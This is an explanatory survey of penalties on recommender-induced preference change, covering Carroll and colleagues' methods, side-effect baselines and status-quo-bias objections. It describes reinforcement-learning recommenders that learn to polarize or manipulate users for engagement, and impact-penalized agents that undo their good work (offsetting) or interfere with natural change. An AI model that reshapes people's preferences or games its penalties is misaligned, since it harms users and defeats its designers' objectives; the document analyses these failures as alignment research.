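# Status-Quo Bias and Paternalism Objections to Penalizing Preference Change

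## How a penalty on preference change works

A recommender system is software that selects which videos, posts, songs or products each user sees. It predicts what the user will click, watch or buy, and the items it shows can change what the user later wants. A penalty on preference change is a proposal to limit this influence by lowering the system's score during training when it moves users' preferences away from some reference point. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full version. Critics, some of whom design such penalties themselves, object that the penalty favors people's current tastes and replaces the user's judgment with a designer's.

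Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. Recommender research mostly uses a narrower notion, a set of numbers that predicts which item a person will pick now. Carroll and colleagues admit that this notion is not well suited to capturing long-term preferences.

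People's preferences often change without a system's influence. An *induced preference shift* is the part of the change that a system's behavior causes. To isolate that part, a designer needs a *baseline*, the preferences against which to measure the system's influence. Critics often rely on two older terms. *Status-quo bias* is a preference for the present state merely because it is the present state. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good, as when a platform hides gambling videos from an adult who wants to watch them.

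### Why a recommender gains by changing its users

Platforms commonly score their recommenders on *engagement*, which is measured use, such as clicks or viewing, that they treat as a sign of value to the user. A *myopic* system maximizes only the immediate reward of each recommendation. A *long-horizon* system maximizes total reward over many future steps, usually through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn more reward. It can therefore increase its total reward with recommendations that earn less now but change the user in ways that earn more later.

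A system can get more reward from some tastes than from others. A platform may hold more content for one interest than for another, and a strong taste for one kind of video can bring more clicks than a mild interest in several. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob dislikes conspiracy videos. The first one he is shown gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one gives +100. The system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. The paper also proves a more general result for cases in which a person can have only two sets of preferences and cannot go back once changed. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it by any fixed margin, changing the person is optimal once the horizon is long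 enough.

No one has to program the system to manipulate users, because their changing tastes are part of the environment it models to earn reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) found that, in a simulation of political content, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently used its early recommendations to polarize simulated users, after which its later recommendations succeeded more often. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already described the general pattern, in which an algorithm's own behavior changes the population it serves. The countermeasure it tested worked in small test environments but not well in its content-recommendation experiments.

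Making the system myopic is an obvious remedy, but only a partial one. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out and removes the incentive for influence whose rewards come late. It also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets the next click but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, unlike one with a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A myopic system gains nothing from the user's future tastes, but it can still change them as a side effect that its score doesn't measure.

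An engagement score doesn't measure preference change, whether it covers a short period or a long one. A system could completely replace a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user kept clicking. The 2022 proposal makes preference change part of the score.

### Forecasting the shift

Carroll and colleagues first need to know how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$, a list of numbers, and the item the user picks as a vector $x_t$ of the same length. The value the user gets from the item is the dot product of the two:

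$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t .$$

It is high when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. At each step, the recommender offers a slate (a list of items), the user picks an item, and the user's internal state, including their preferences, updates.

A platform's logs record the slates users were shown and the items they chose, but not their preferences. To infer preferences, the method assumes a *choice model*, a fixed rule under which a user is more likely to pick an item the more the user values it, with some randomness. The method then trains a neural network on the logs. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, and the choice model converts that distribution into predicted choices. Training corrects the network where its predictions differ from users' actual choices, so the network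 learns how preferences change without anyone specifying the rule in advance.

Forecasting then works by simulation. The new recommender offers a slate, the network simulates the user's choice, the choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats over many runs. The penalty also requires estimating what this user would want by now if a different recommender had served them from the beginning, which is harder. One network infers the user's initial preferences from later behavior, and another predicts how those preferences would have changed under the alternative recommender.

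The penalty depends heavily on the choice model used to estimate preferences. The paper suggests that estimating them would be too difficult without this model or a comparable assumption, and it acknowledges that different preferences can produce exactly the same pattern of choices. The penalty therefore punishes departures from preferences that nobody observes.

### From "safe shifts" to a penalty

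The paper lists a few changes it treats as trustworthy, called "safe shifts", and counts distance from them as a reason for suspicion, without trying to define a bad change. The paper admits that any such list will be incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless systems.

They use two baselines. The *initial-preference baseline*, which they call very crude, is fixed at the user's preferences when measurement began. *Natural drift* is how the user's preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, they write, this would be the path taken by an all-knowing user with direct access to all content. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that offers random slates. Both baselines have weaknesses, and the 2024 paper describes several of them.

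For a recommender $\pi$ and a baseline $u^{\text{safe}}$, the distance is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The first term is the value of the chosen item to the user as the user now is. The second is the value the same item would have had under the baseline preferences. Training maximizes engagement minus two such distances, each multiplied by a *penalty weight*, the number that sets how much the penalty counts:

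$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}\big] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi},u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{nat}}).$$

Substituting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0 + \nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{nat}}\big].$$

As long as the two weights sum to less than one, penalizing the shift is therefore the same as adding a reward for items that the user would also have valued under the baseline preferences. In the experiments, all three terms count equally ($\nu_1=\nu_2=\tfrac13$), so only a third of the weight falls on what the user currently wants. If the two weights summed to one, current preferences would drop out of the objective.

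$D$ therefore depends on the items, and it can be zero or even negative for a user who has changed a great deal, so it is not a distance between two states of mind. In the following example, all vectors have length one, so value is the cosine of the angle between taste and item, and the only baseline is the initial one. A listener began with a taste for folk music, at 0°, and now prefers electronic music, at 60°.

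- A purely electronic track, at 60°, is worth 1 to the listener now and would have been worth 0.5 at the start. The distance is 0.5.
- A folk-electronic hybrid, at 30°, is worth 0.87 on either measure. The distance is zero, although the listener's taste has moved by 60°.
- A folk song, at 0°, is worth 0.5 now and was worth 1 then. The distance is −0.5, which the objective treats as a bonus.

A change toward things the user would have liked anyway therefore incurs little or no penalty. The penalty is largest when a system serves a new taste for something the user once disliked. The formula does not account for how the taste arose, so the system can receive the same penalty for a user drawn into conspiracy videos as for one who has learned to enjoy difficult music.

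Because the user chooses the items, the system can score well on the baseline terms in two ways. It can offer items that suit the baseline preferences, or it can influence the user's tastes to stay close to the baseline so that the user keeps choosing such items.

### The simulation

Testing the method required knowing users' true preferences, so the experiment used simulated users. Tastes and items were points on a circle. Most users began near 130°, and at each step they tended to adopt more "convenient" preferences, meaning ones better satisfied by the feed they expected. The simulation also gave recommenders an incentive to manipulate users. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them, and this effect was much stronger at 270°. Under random slates, users drifted mostly toward 80°. The long-horizon recommender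 drove them to 270°, some 140 degrees from where they started, and the myopic one pushed them in the same direction less strongly.

The dataset for the user model held 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. The main comparison used the true simulated users instead of the learned model for both training and evaluation, so that errors in the model would not affect the results. The figures are cumulative rewards, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

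| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had, on balance, no value under users' initial preferences. With the penalty, value under initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21 and value under natural drift rose from −1.09 to 4.57, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 percent, which a platform probably wouldn't consider slight.

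The paper treats the sum as a better proxy for true value than any one of its parts, but the penalized systems were trained on that sum, so a high score shows that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the two baselines deserve their weight, which no simulation can settle.

In the last row, the chosen items were worth more under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their preferences at the time of choosing (5.28). By the paper's formula, the distance from the initial baseline was about −0.9. The penalized system went beyond restraint and served its users' earlier tastes better than their current ones.

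Oddly, adding the penalty to the myopic systems raised all three measures, including engagement, which rose from 5.71 to 6.20. A myopic system looks only one step ahead and doesn't maximize total engagement, so a change to its objective can raise the total by accident. The paper describes the behavior of its penalized myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned user model, and the results there are mostly encouraging. A long-horizon system trained with the penalty entirely inside the learned model still scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for its unpenalized counterpart. The learned model ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the unpenalized one, which is the kind of system the measure is meant to catch, at 7.17, more than double its true score.

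### What is known from real platforms

The paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to real people, whose preferences also respond to beliefs about the world and not just to the mix of content in a feed. It also acknowledges that not every real setting will reward manipulation as its own did. There is no known test of the penalty on real users, or deployment of it, in the research literature up to 2026. Limited access is one likely reason, as *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) observes that algorithms that account for changing preferences depend on large industry platforms for evaluation on human users.

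*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment to the random-slate baseline, a trial with 8 million users of an Indian video platform. About 2 million of them received randomly chosen posts, while the rest kept their personalized feed. Over a month, the random feed cut time on the platform by 35 percent. A later survey found no detectable difference between the two groups' political attitudes, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Kalra explains the results with a model in which users' preferences are fixed. If most users' preferences are in fact fixed, there would be little change for a penalty to prevent.

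In a field experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and, unlike the intervention in the Indian trial, shifted political opinion in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, according to a summary by the University of St. Gallen. The Indian trial also removed personalization and found no change in attitudes, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Switching a feed off may not return people to where they would have been without it, which makes natural drift hard to observe even with a platform's cooperation.

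*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to measure how hard it is for users to change their preferences. It finds that change became harder over the period for the users it analyzes, all of whom had changed their preferences. The data cannot show that recommendations were the cause. If they were, an ordinary recommender can make people's tastes harder to change even without a penalty on preference change.

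Part of the field works in the opposite direction, deliberately steering users' preferences toward chosen targets. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) belongs to this line of research, called "proactive recommendation", whose stated benefits include breaking up filter bubbles and placing advertisements. Kanwal and Tran (2026) want to regulate influence on preferences without ruling it out. In *Constructive Alignment*, they make bounds against manipulation one of several conditions on how preferences may evolve.

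### The concession and the objections

Carroll and colleagues recognized in 2022 that if their measure only minimized the distance from initial preferences, it would produce a system that works to stop people from changing. They write that "we don't want a system that actively tries to keep the user preferences static", so they combined the two baselines with engagement to hedge among several imperfect notions of value. The 2024 paper, which three of the four wrote with two new co-authors, contains some form of each of the following objections.

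The status-quo objection is that the penalty entrenches the preferences a person started with, or would have developed anyway, even though their timing doesn't make them better than the ones that might have replaced them. The discovery objection is that a system penalized for serving unfamiliar tastes will withhold experiences that users would have come to like. The paternalism objection is that someone must decide which preferences are *authentic*, meaning the person's own, and the penalty leaves that decision to the designer.

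## What change is measured against

Whether a penalty entrenches old tastes depends on the baseline it measures change against, as an example with two items shows. Item A is a cooking video, the vector (1, 0), and item B is a chess video, (0, 1). A user was at first interested only in cooking, with a taste of (1, 0), and now leans toward chess, with a taste of (0.6, 0.8). As before, an item's value is its dot product with the user's taste.

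A recommender that maximizes engagement alone shows the chess video, which scores 0.8 against 0.6 for cooking. Suppose the designer adds each item's value under the initial taste, at a weight of 1. The cooking video gains a full point and the chess video gains nothing, so cooking wins by 1.6 to 0.8. Chess wins only at weights below 0.2, the difference between the two engagement scores. (In the 2022 formula, these weights of 1 and 0.2 correspond to penalty weights of one half and one sixth.)

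A stronger interest in chess would not change the outcome. If the user's taste lies at an angle $\theta$ from cooking, the cooking video scores $\cos\theta + 1$ and the chess video scores $\sin\theta$, which never exceeds 1. Even if the user has lost all interest in cooking, with a taste of (0, 1), the two videos only tie.

This calculation does not account for why the user's taste changed, but the cause matters when natural drift is the baseline. Every added term in the following table has a weight of 1.

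| Added to engagement | Cooking | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value under the initial taste | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Value under natural drift, if the user would have changed anyway | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Value under natural drift, if the system caused the whole change | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both values, if the user would have changed anyway | 2.2 | 1.6 |

If the user would have come to prefer chess anyway, natural drift matches the present taste and chess wins. But the 2022 experiments used both baselines and gave all three terms equal weight, as in the last row, where cooking wins again even though the system did not cause the change. With natural drift added, chess loses when the weight on the initial taste reaches 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the entrenchment is weaker but still there.

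### Holding tastes still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, go further and make the initial taste itself the goal. In their model, users move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. If $x_t$ is the recommended item and $u_t$ the user's taste, both of length one, the next taste is

$$u_{t+1} \propto u_t + \eta_t\,(u_t^{\top}x_t)\,x_t ,$$

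rescaled to length one. The number $\eta_t$ sets how sensitive the user is to a recommendation.

High engagement is almost trivially easy to get from such a user. The recommender can choose any item the user likes even slightly and repeat it until the user's taste converges on it, having learned hardly anything about the user. Dean and Morgenstern find this goal unsatisfying and instead reward the recommender for "stationary preferences":

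$$r_t = u_t^{\top}u_0 .$$

The reward is 1 when the user's taste is exactly where it began, and it falls as the taste moves away. This formula compares tastes directly, whereas the 2022 distance compares the values of items.

Always showing the item closest to the user's initial taste works best only if some item matches that taste exactly. Suppose the closest item lies 30° away. Each showing pulls the user's taste toward it, and the taste ends up 30° from where it began. The reward settles at about 0.87, and the recommender loses about 0.13 at every later step. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss from repeating any item that doesn't exactly match the initial taste grows in proportion to time.

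The paper's solution is to recommend items at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose one item is 30° to the left of the initial taste and another is 30° to the right, and the recommender shows each half the time. Their pulls cancel on average, and if the taste strays toward one item, the other pulls it back harder. Formally, the initial taste must be the dominant eigenvector of the average of the matrices $xx^{\top}$ over the recommended items, which is the direction in which the recommendations reinforce taste most strongly. The total loss then grows only logarithmically.

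The method works only if the recommender knows the initial taste, the user's sensitivity declines over time, and the catalog contains suitable items. At constant sensitivity, each new item keeps moving the taste, so it never settles. The method also fails if the two items are 60° to either side instead of 30°, because a user who strays toward one likes the other too little for it to pull them back. The paper gives conditions under which the initial taste could be recovered from ratings, but leaves an algorithm for doing so from noisy ratings to future work.

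A system that pursues this goal can also reverse a change. The user in the two-item example now has a stationary-preference reward of 0.6. With a sensitivity of 0.5, one cooking video moves their taste to about (0.75, 0.66) and raises the reward to 0.75, while one chess video would lower it to 0.45. After the cooking video, engagement alone also favors cooking, so the user's own clicks appear to justify serving the old taste that the system restored.

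Dean and Morgenstern present stationary preferences as a way to avoid manipulation, and in their model the two goals coincide because only recommendations change people's tastes. They leave preferences that evolve through internal processes to future work. If people's tastes change in that way, keeping them fixed requires influencing those people. The random method could do this, since the designer can aim it at any taste the catalog supports, including the initial one.

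### Interference

Researchers studying *side effects*, the unintended changes a software agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task, had already found a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that their "safe shifts" correspond to the choice of baseline in that research. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give an agent a reward for its task minus a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline state. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, so the agent can improve its score by preventing them. They call this *interference*.

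The paper shows this in a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no action can restore the starting state, so a penalty for losing access to earlier states counts the meal as damage.

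A score of 1 means the agent left the sushi alone, and 0 means it took the sushi away. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. When the baseline was the starting state, it scored 0 under both penalties that were sensitive to the size of a change, so adding a penalty for side effects made the agent do more harm. Under a cruder penalty, which was set to the maximum for any irreversible change, the agent avoided interfering only because the starting state was lost whatever it did, so the penalty was always the same. When the baseline was what the world would have been like if the agent had done nothing, the agent came close to the best possible score under all the penalties.

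The experiment involves objects, not preferences, but the same reasoning applies. If a teenager loses interest in cartoons for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a penalty based on the teenager's initial taste still counts the change against the recommender. The recommender can reduce the penalty by showing cartoons again. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review several possible baselines and reject the starting state for this reason, writing that "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world."

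### Serving the person someone used to be

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to compare such choices. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has world states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic-reward model* (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, written $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

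The same action can therefore have several scores, and a designer must decide which one counts. Sometimes one course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have, and then the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise the paper calls the situation "normatively ambiguous", meaning that the model alone cannot settle what the AI should do. Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences is one way to decide:

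$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the AI's action and $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start. The objective is intuitively appealing because a system that gets no credit for satisfying new preferences would seem to have no incentive to create them.

In the 2024 model's conspiracy example, Bob initially values each conspiracy video at −100. He comes to value them at +100, but only for as long as the system keeps showing them to him. When change is measured from Bob's original preferences, the initial-preference objective gives the answer most people would want, which is never to show him the videos.

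If measurement begins after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, the same objective requires the system to keep showing him the videos. If some chance event then returns him to his original state, he again values the videos at −100, but the system still counts each one as +100. Its best course is therefore to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is *lock-in*, the entrenchment of the preferences a person held at one time against later change. Which preferences become entrenched depends on when the system started measuring.

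Carroll and colleagues point out that resetting the baseline from time to time may not solve the problem, because someone whose preferences are already locked in may ask for more of the same. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

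Serving initial preferences can also change them. The paper adapts an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and value each further step of that life at −10.

Derek initially wants a poet's life most, so an assistant that judges by his initial preferences should push him into it and keep him there. This makes him hate being a poet, but the assistant ignores his complaints because they come from his new preferences, which do not count. Each step is worth −10 by his current standard, so after a hundred steps he has lost 1,000 points. The −10 could be any negative number, so the result can be arbitrarily bad for him.

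Dean and Morgenstern's reward would not have this effect. It compares Derek's present preferences with his initial ones, so the assistant does best by leaving him as he is, with his ambition unfulfilled. Under the initial-preference objective, the assistant instead fulfills the ambition, but Derek loses the preferences behind it. The 2022 penalty works more like the initial-preference objective, because it also scores items by the initial taste. A designer who wants to "respect initial preferences" therefore has to choose between preserving them and fulfilling them.

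### Natural drift as a reply

Natural drift is the obvious reply, because it lets the baseline change with the person. The 2024 paper defines it using an *inaction policy*, a hypothetical policy under which the system does nothing. The person's cognitive state would still change under that policy, in ways that are partly a matter of chance, and the natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then:

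$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. This objective removes much of the lock-in. If measurement begins when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the baseline reflects that he would return to his original state if left alone. His preference for conspiracy videos still counts at the first step, but after that the baseline is the original Bob, and the system should stop showing him those videos. Likewise, the teenager who tires of cartoons would have tired of them anyway, so the objective doesn't reward the system for bringing them back.

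Using natural drift as the baseline does not help Derek. Without the assistant, he would keep wanting to be a poet but not become one, and an assistant acting on those preferences would push him. The objective then causes the departure from natural drift that it was supposed to prevent.

Natural drift is also hard to estimate. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues approximated it with random slates of content, which at least prevent the recommender from steering users, including by changing what they believe about the range of content available. But a random feed can still change people, as it changed the simulated users in that study.

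The effect of random recommendations depends on the catalog. In Dean and Morgenstern's analysis, independent random recommendations pull a user's taste toward the dominant direction of the items on offer, if the user's sensitivity declines and their taste starts not too far from that direction. Suppose a platform has four cooking videos for every chess video and chooses among them at random. If the same conditions hold, a user who began with a mixed taste closer to cooking ends up interested only in cooking. A designer using this baseline would call that change natural, although a different catalog would have produced a different change. Real users can also watch less, as they did with the random feed in Kalra's trial. The baseline then describes people who use the platform less, whose lives may or may not resemble what they would be without it.

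### When doing nothing is a poor standard

Even a perfect prediction of what would happen if an AI did nothing would not guarantee a safe baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Inaction is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but for a system that has to keep acting, a designer must define some other safe default, and the paper describes this as an unsolved problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related failure on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so a penalty measured against that outcome does not count spilled coffee as a side effect.

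An AI assistant can be in a similar position. If it has been talking for an hour with someone in distress, ending the conversation also influences that person. If change is measured against what would happen if the assistant were silent, the harm of stopping counts as the normal course of events and the benefit of continuing counts as a deviation.

Measuring against inaction can also give an agent a reason to undo its good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under most of the penalties they tested with this baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They call this *offsetting*.

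The equivalent for preferences would be a language-learning app that earns its reward when a learner passes an exam. The learner now enjoys the language, and wouldn't have without the app. If the penalty applies while that enjoyment lasts, the app can reduce the penalty after the exam by making the lessons dull. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. The learner, for example, may have moved abroad because they enjoyed the language.

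Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by using as the baseline, at each step, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. For preferences, however, each new baseline includes any changes the system has already made to the user's preferences. Lindner and colleagues add that some offsetting is desirable, as when a robot closes a door it opened on its way out, and that existing baselines either remove all incentive to offset or also allow harmful offsetting.

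Another objection to the natural-drift baseline is that natural changes can be bad. Carroll and colleagues say only that natural evolution "is not guaranteed to be 'perfect'", but some cases are worse than that suggests. People develop gambling habits through friends and learn contempt for a minority from their neighbors, without any help from a recommender. If item B in the two-item example is a betting video and the user picked up the habit offline, the natural-drift baseline still favors B by 1.6 to 1.2, as it did for chess. The initial-preference baseline would favor cooking, which many people would say is the better answer here. Neither baseline is better in every case, because neither measures whether a change was good for the person.

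A natural-drift baseline also excludes improvement beyond what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues point to educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly for their beneficial influence. If a person would have stayed anxious without the chatbot, the objective judges the chatbot's help by the preferences that person would have had while anxious. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about side effects in general. An industrial AI that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide should use it, but a penalty on all impact would discourage it from doing so.

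The 2024 paper acknowledges that it is difficult to say what inaction means in practice. It defends the concept as a tool for theoretical analysis and argues that designers should be even more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is a reasonable defense of using inaction to detect influence, but it gives less support to using inaction as the standard for what a person ought to want.

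### Why a strict rule leaves only inaction

The natural-shifts objective doesn't forbid influence, as Derek's case shows. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter version, which serves the person's current preferences but prohibits any departure from natural drift:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

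Here $H$ is the number of steps. The condition requires each possible course of the person's cognitive states to be as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. The system can then serve the person's current preferences without manipulation, since it cannot change them to its own advantage.

The condition is an equality, so it rules out even small or welcome effects. An assistant may not encourage Derek at all, because encouragement would change him. It may not teach anyone anything that alters how they evaluate its later actions, since $\theta$ includes beliefs as well as tastes. It may help only by changing the world in ways that leave the person's evaluations on their natural course. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing meets this condition. The paper's alternative, a rule that requires agreement among all of a person's possible selves, often leads to inaction too.

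Dean and Morgenstern's model shows how little the condition permits a recommender to do. In that model, tastes do not change on their own, so natural drift is zero. Under the update rule, a single recommendation leaves the user's taste unchanged only if the item matches that taste exactly, is its exact opposite, or leaves the user indifferent. The exact opposite is allowed because it only confirms the user's existing dislike. Their random method doesn't meet the condition, because it keeps tastes only nearly constant.

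A penalty is more flexible, because it discourages departures from the baseline without forbidding them. But the right weight for the penalty can be hard to find. Lindner and colleagues consider environments where ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects. There, a high weight stops the agent from acting, and a weight low enough to let it act may also let it do harm. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may take the agent directly from inaction to unsafe behavior. Recommenders and assistants may face a similar problem, since almost everything they show or say can affect what a person wants next.

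## Whether favoring present preferences is a bias

A designer may have good reasons to favor the preferences a person already has, such as the effort or danger of changing them. The charge of status-quo bias is that the designer has no such reason and favors those preferences merely because they came first.

### The experiments behind the term

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) introduced the term and a simple way to detect the bias, which is to keep the options the same and change only which one is already in place. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked whether to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle in a moderate-risk stock, a high-risk stock, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. Some students read that they had inherited money to invest. Others read that a significant part of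 the inheritance was already in one of the four investments, and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

Among students who inherited money, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent when the inheritance was already in municipal bonds and 21 percent when it was in something else. The groups were small, with only 19 students seeing the version with municipal bonds in place, but most options in the questionnaire followed the same pattern. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share $p$ of people would choose an option when nothing is already in place, about $0.17 + 0.83p$ will choose it when it is in place, and $0.83p$ will choose it when another option is. With four equally popular options, about 38 percent of people would choose the one in place and about 21 percent would choose each of the others.

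In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two experiments, each with just over 300 American participants. They found the bias again for investments, job offers and a safety budget, but hardly at all for the color of a new car. They suggest that the expense or effort of changing, and uncertainty about the result, may explain the difference. A car buyer only has to tell the dealer and knows what the new color will be, whereas someone considering a new job may expect expense or effort not described in the question. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be reasonable caution.

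We can test a penalty on preference change in the same way. The user in the earlier two-item example now leans toward chess, but a penalty based on the initial taste made cooking win by 1.6 to 0.8. If measurement had begun today, with everything else the same, chess would win by 1.6 to 1.2. A designer could have a reason to trust the earlier taste more, for example because the recommender had not yet influenced the user. Without such a reason, the penalty fits the definition of status-quo bias.

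### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether reasons are missing. Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing some quantity needs to explain why the present amount can't be improved on. If they can't, there is reason to suspect an irrational bias. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. People who oppose raising it usually oppose lowering it too, yet the present level is unlikely to be the best. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) restates the test for preferences of any kind.

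Tastes are hard to test this way because a move from folk to electronic music has no opposite, but a person's openness to new tastes can go up or down. Suppose a designer objects both to a recommender that makes people more willing to try unfamiliar things and to one that makes them more set in their ways. The designer then has to explain why people's current openness is the right amount. That would be quite a coincidence, since openness depends on their upbringing, free time and past feeds.

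The *double reversal test* adds a second step. Bostrom and Ord imagine a chemical in the water supply that will lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment that permanently raises it enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. Later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than they were originally. If people would then refuse a further treatment to bring intelligence back down, they would struggle to argue that raising it was a bad idea to begin with.

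The equivalent for tastes could be a music lover whose exhausting new job inclines her to replay old albums. Her assistant plays her unfamiliar artists, and she forms a habit that keeps her as open to new music as before. When the job ends, the habit remains, and she is more open than she has ever been. Few people would want the assistant to narrow her tastes again, but a penalty measured against natural drift would give it a reason to.

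Refusing to narrow her tastes doesn't prove that more openness is better. People may simply dislike interfering with her twice, or think she has arranged her life around the new music. But these are reasons for leaving her alone, and a designer who relies on them must show they also apply to the original change.

### Costs, risks and changes that can't be undone

The most straightforward reason to favor the status quo is *transition costs*. Nebel gives the example of the metric system, which might be better for the United States but would be expensive to adopt. People also build up things whose value to them depends on their tastes. A folk musician who stopped liking folk music would get less out of their instruments, skills and friendships.

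Nebel tests whether anything besides transition costs matters by imagining a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right without those costs. The genie will reverse the signs and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. Most changes in what people watch in the evening are probably closer to the genie's offer than to the folk musician's loss, so transition costs cannot justify a large penalty on all of them. They support penalizing a system for the disruption it causes, which the distance between a person's old and new tastes does not measure.

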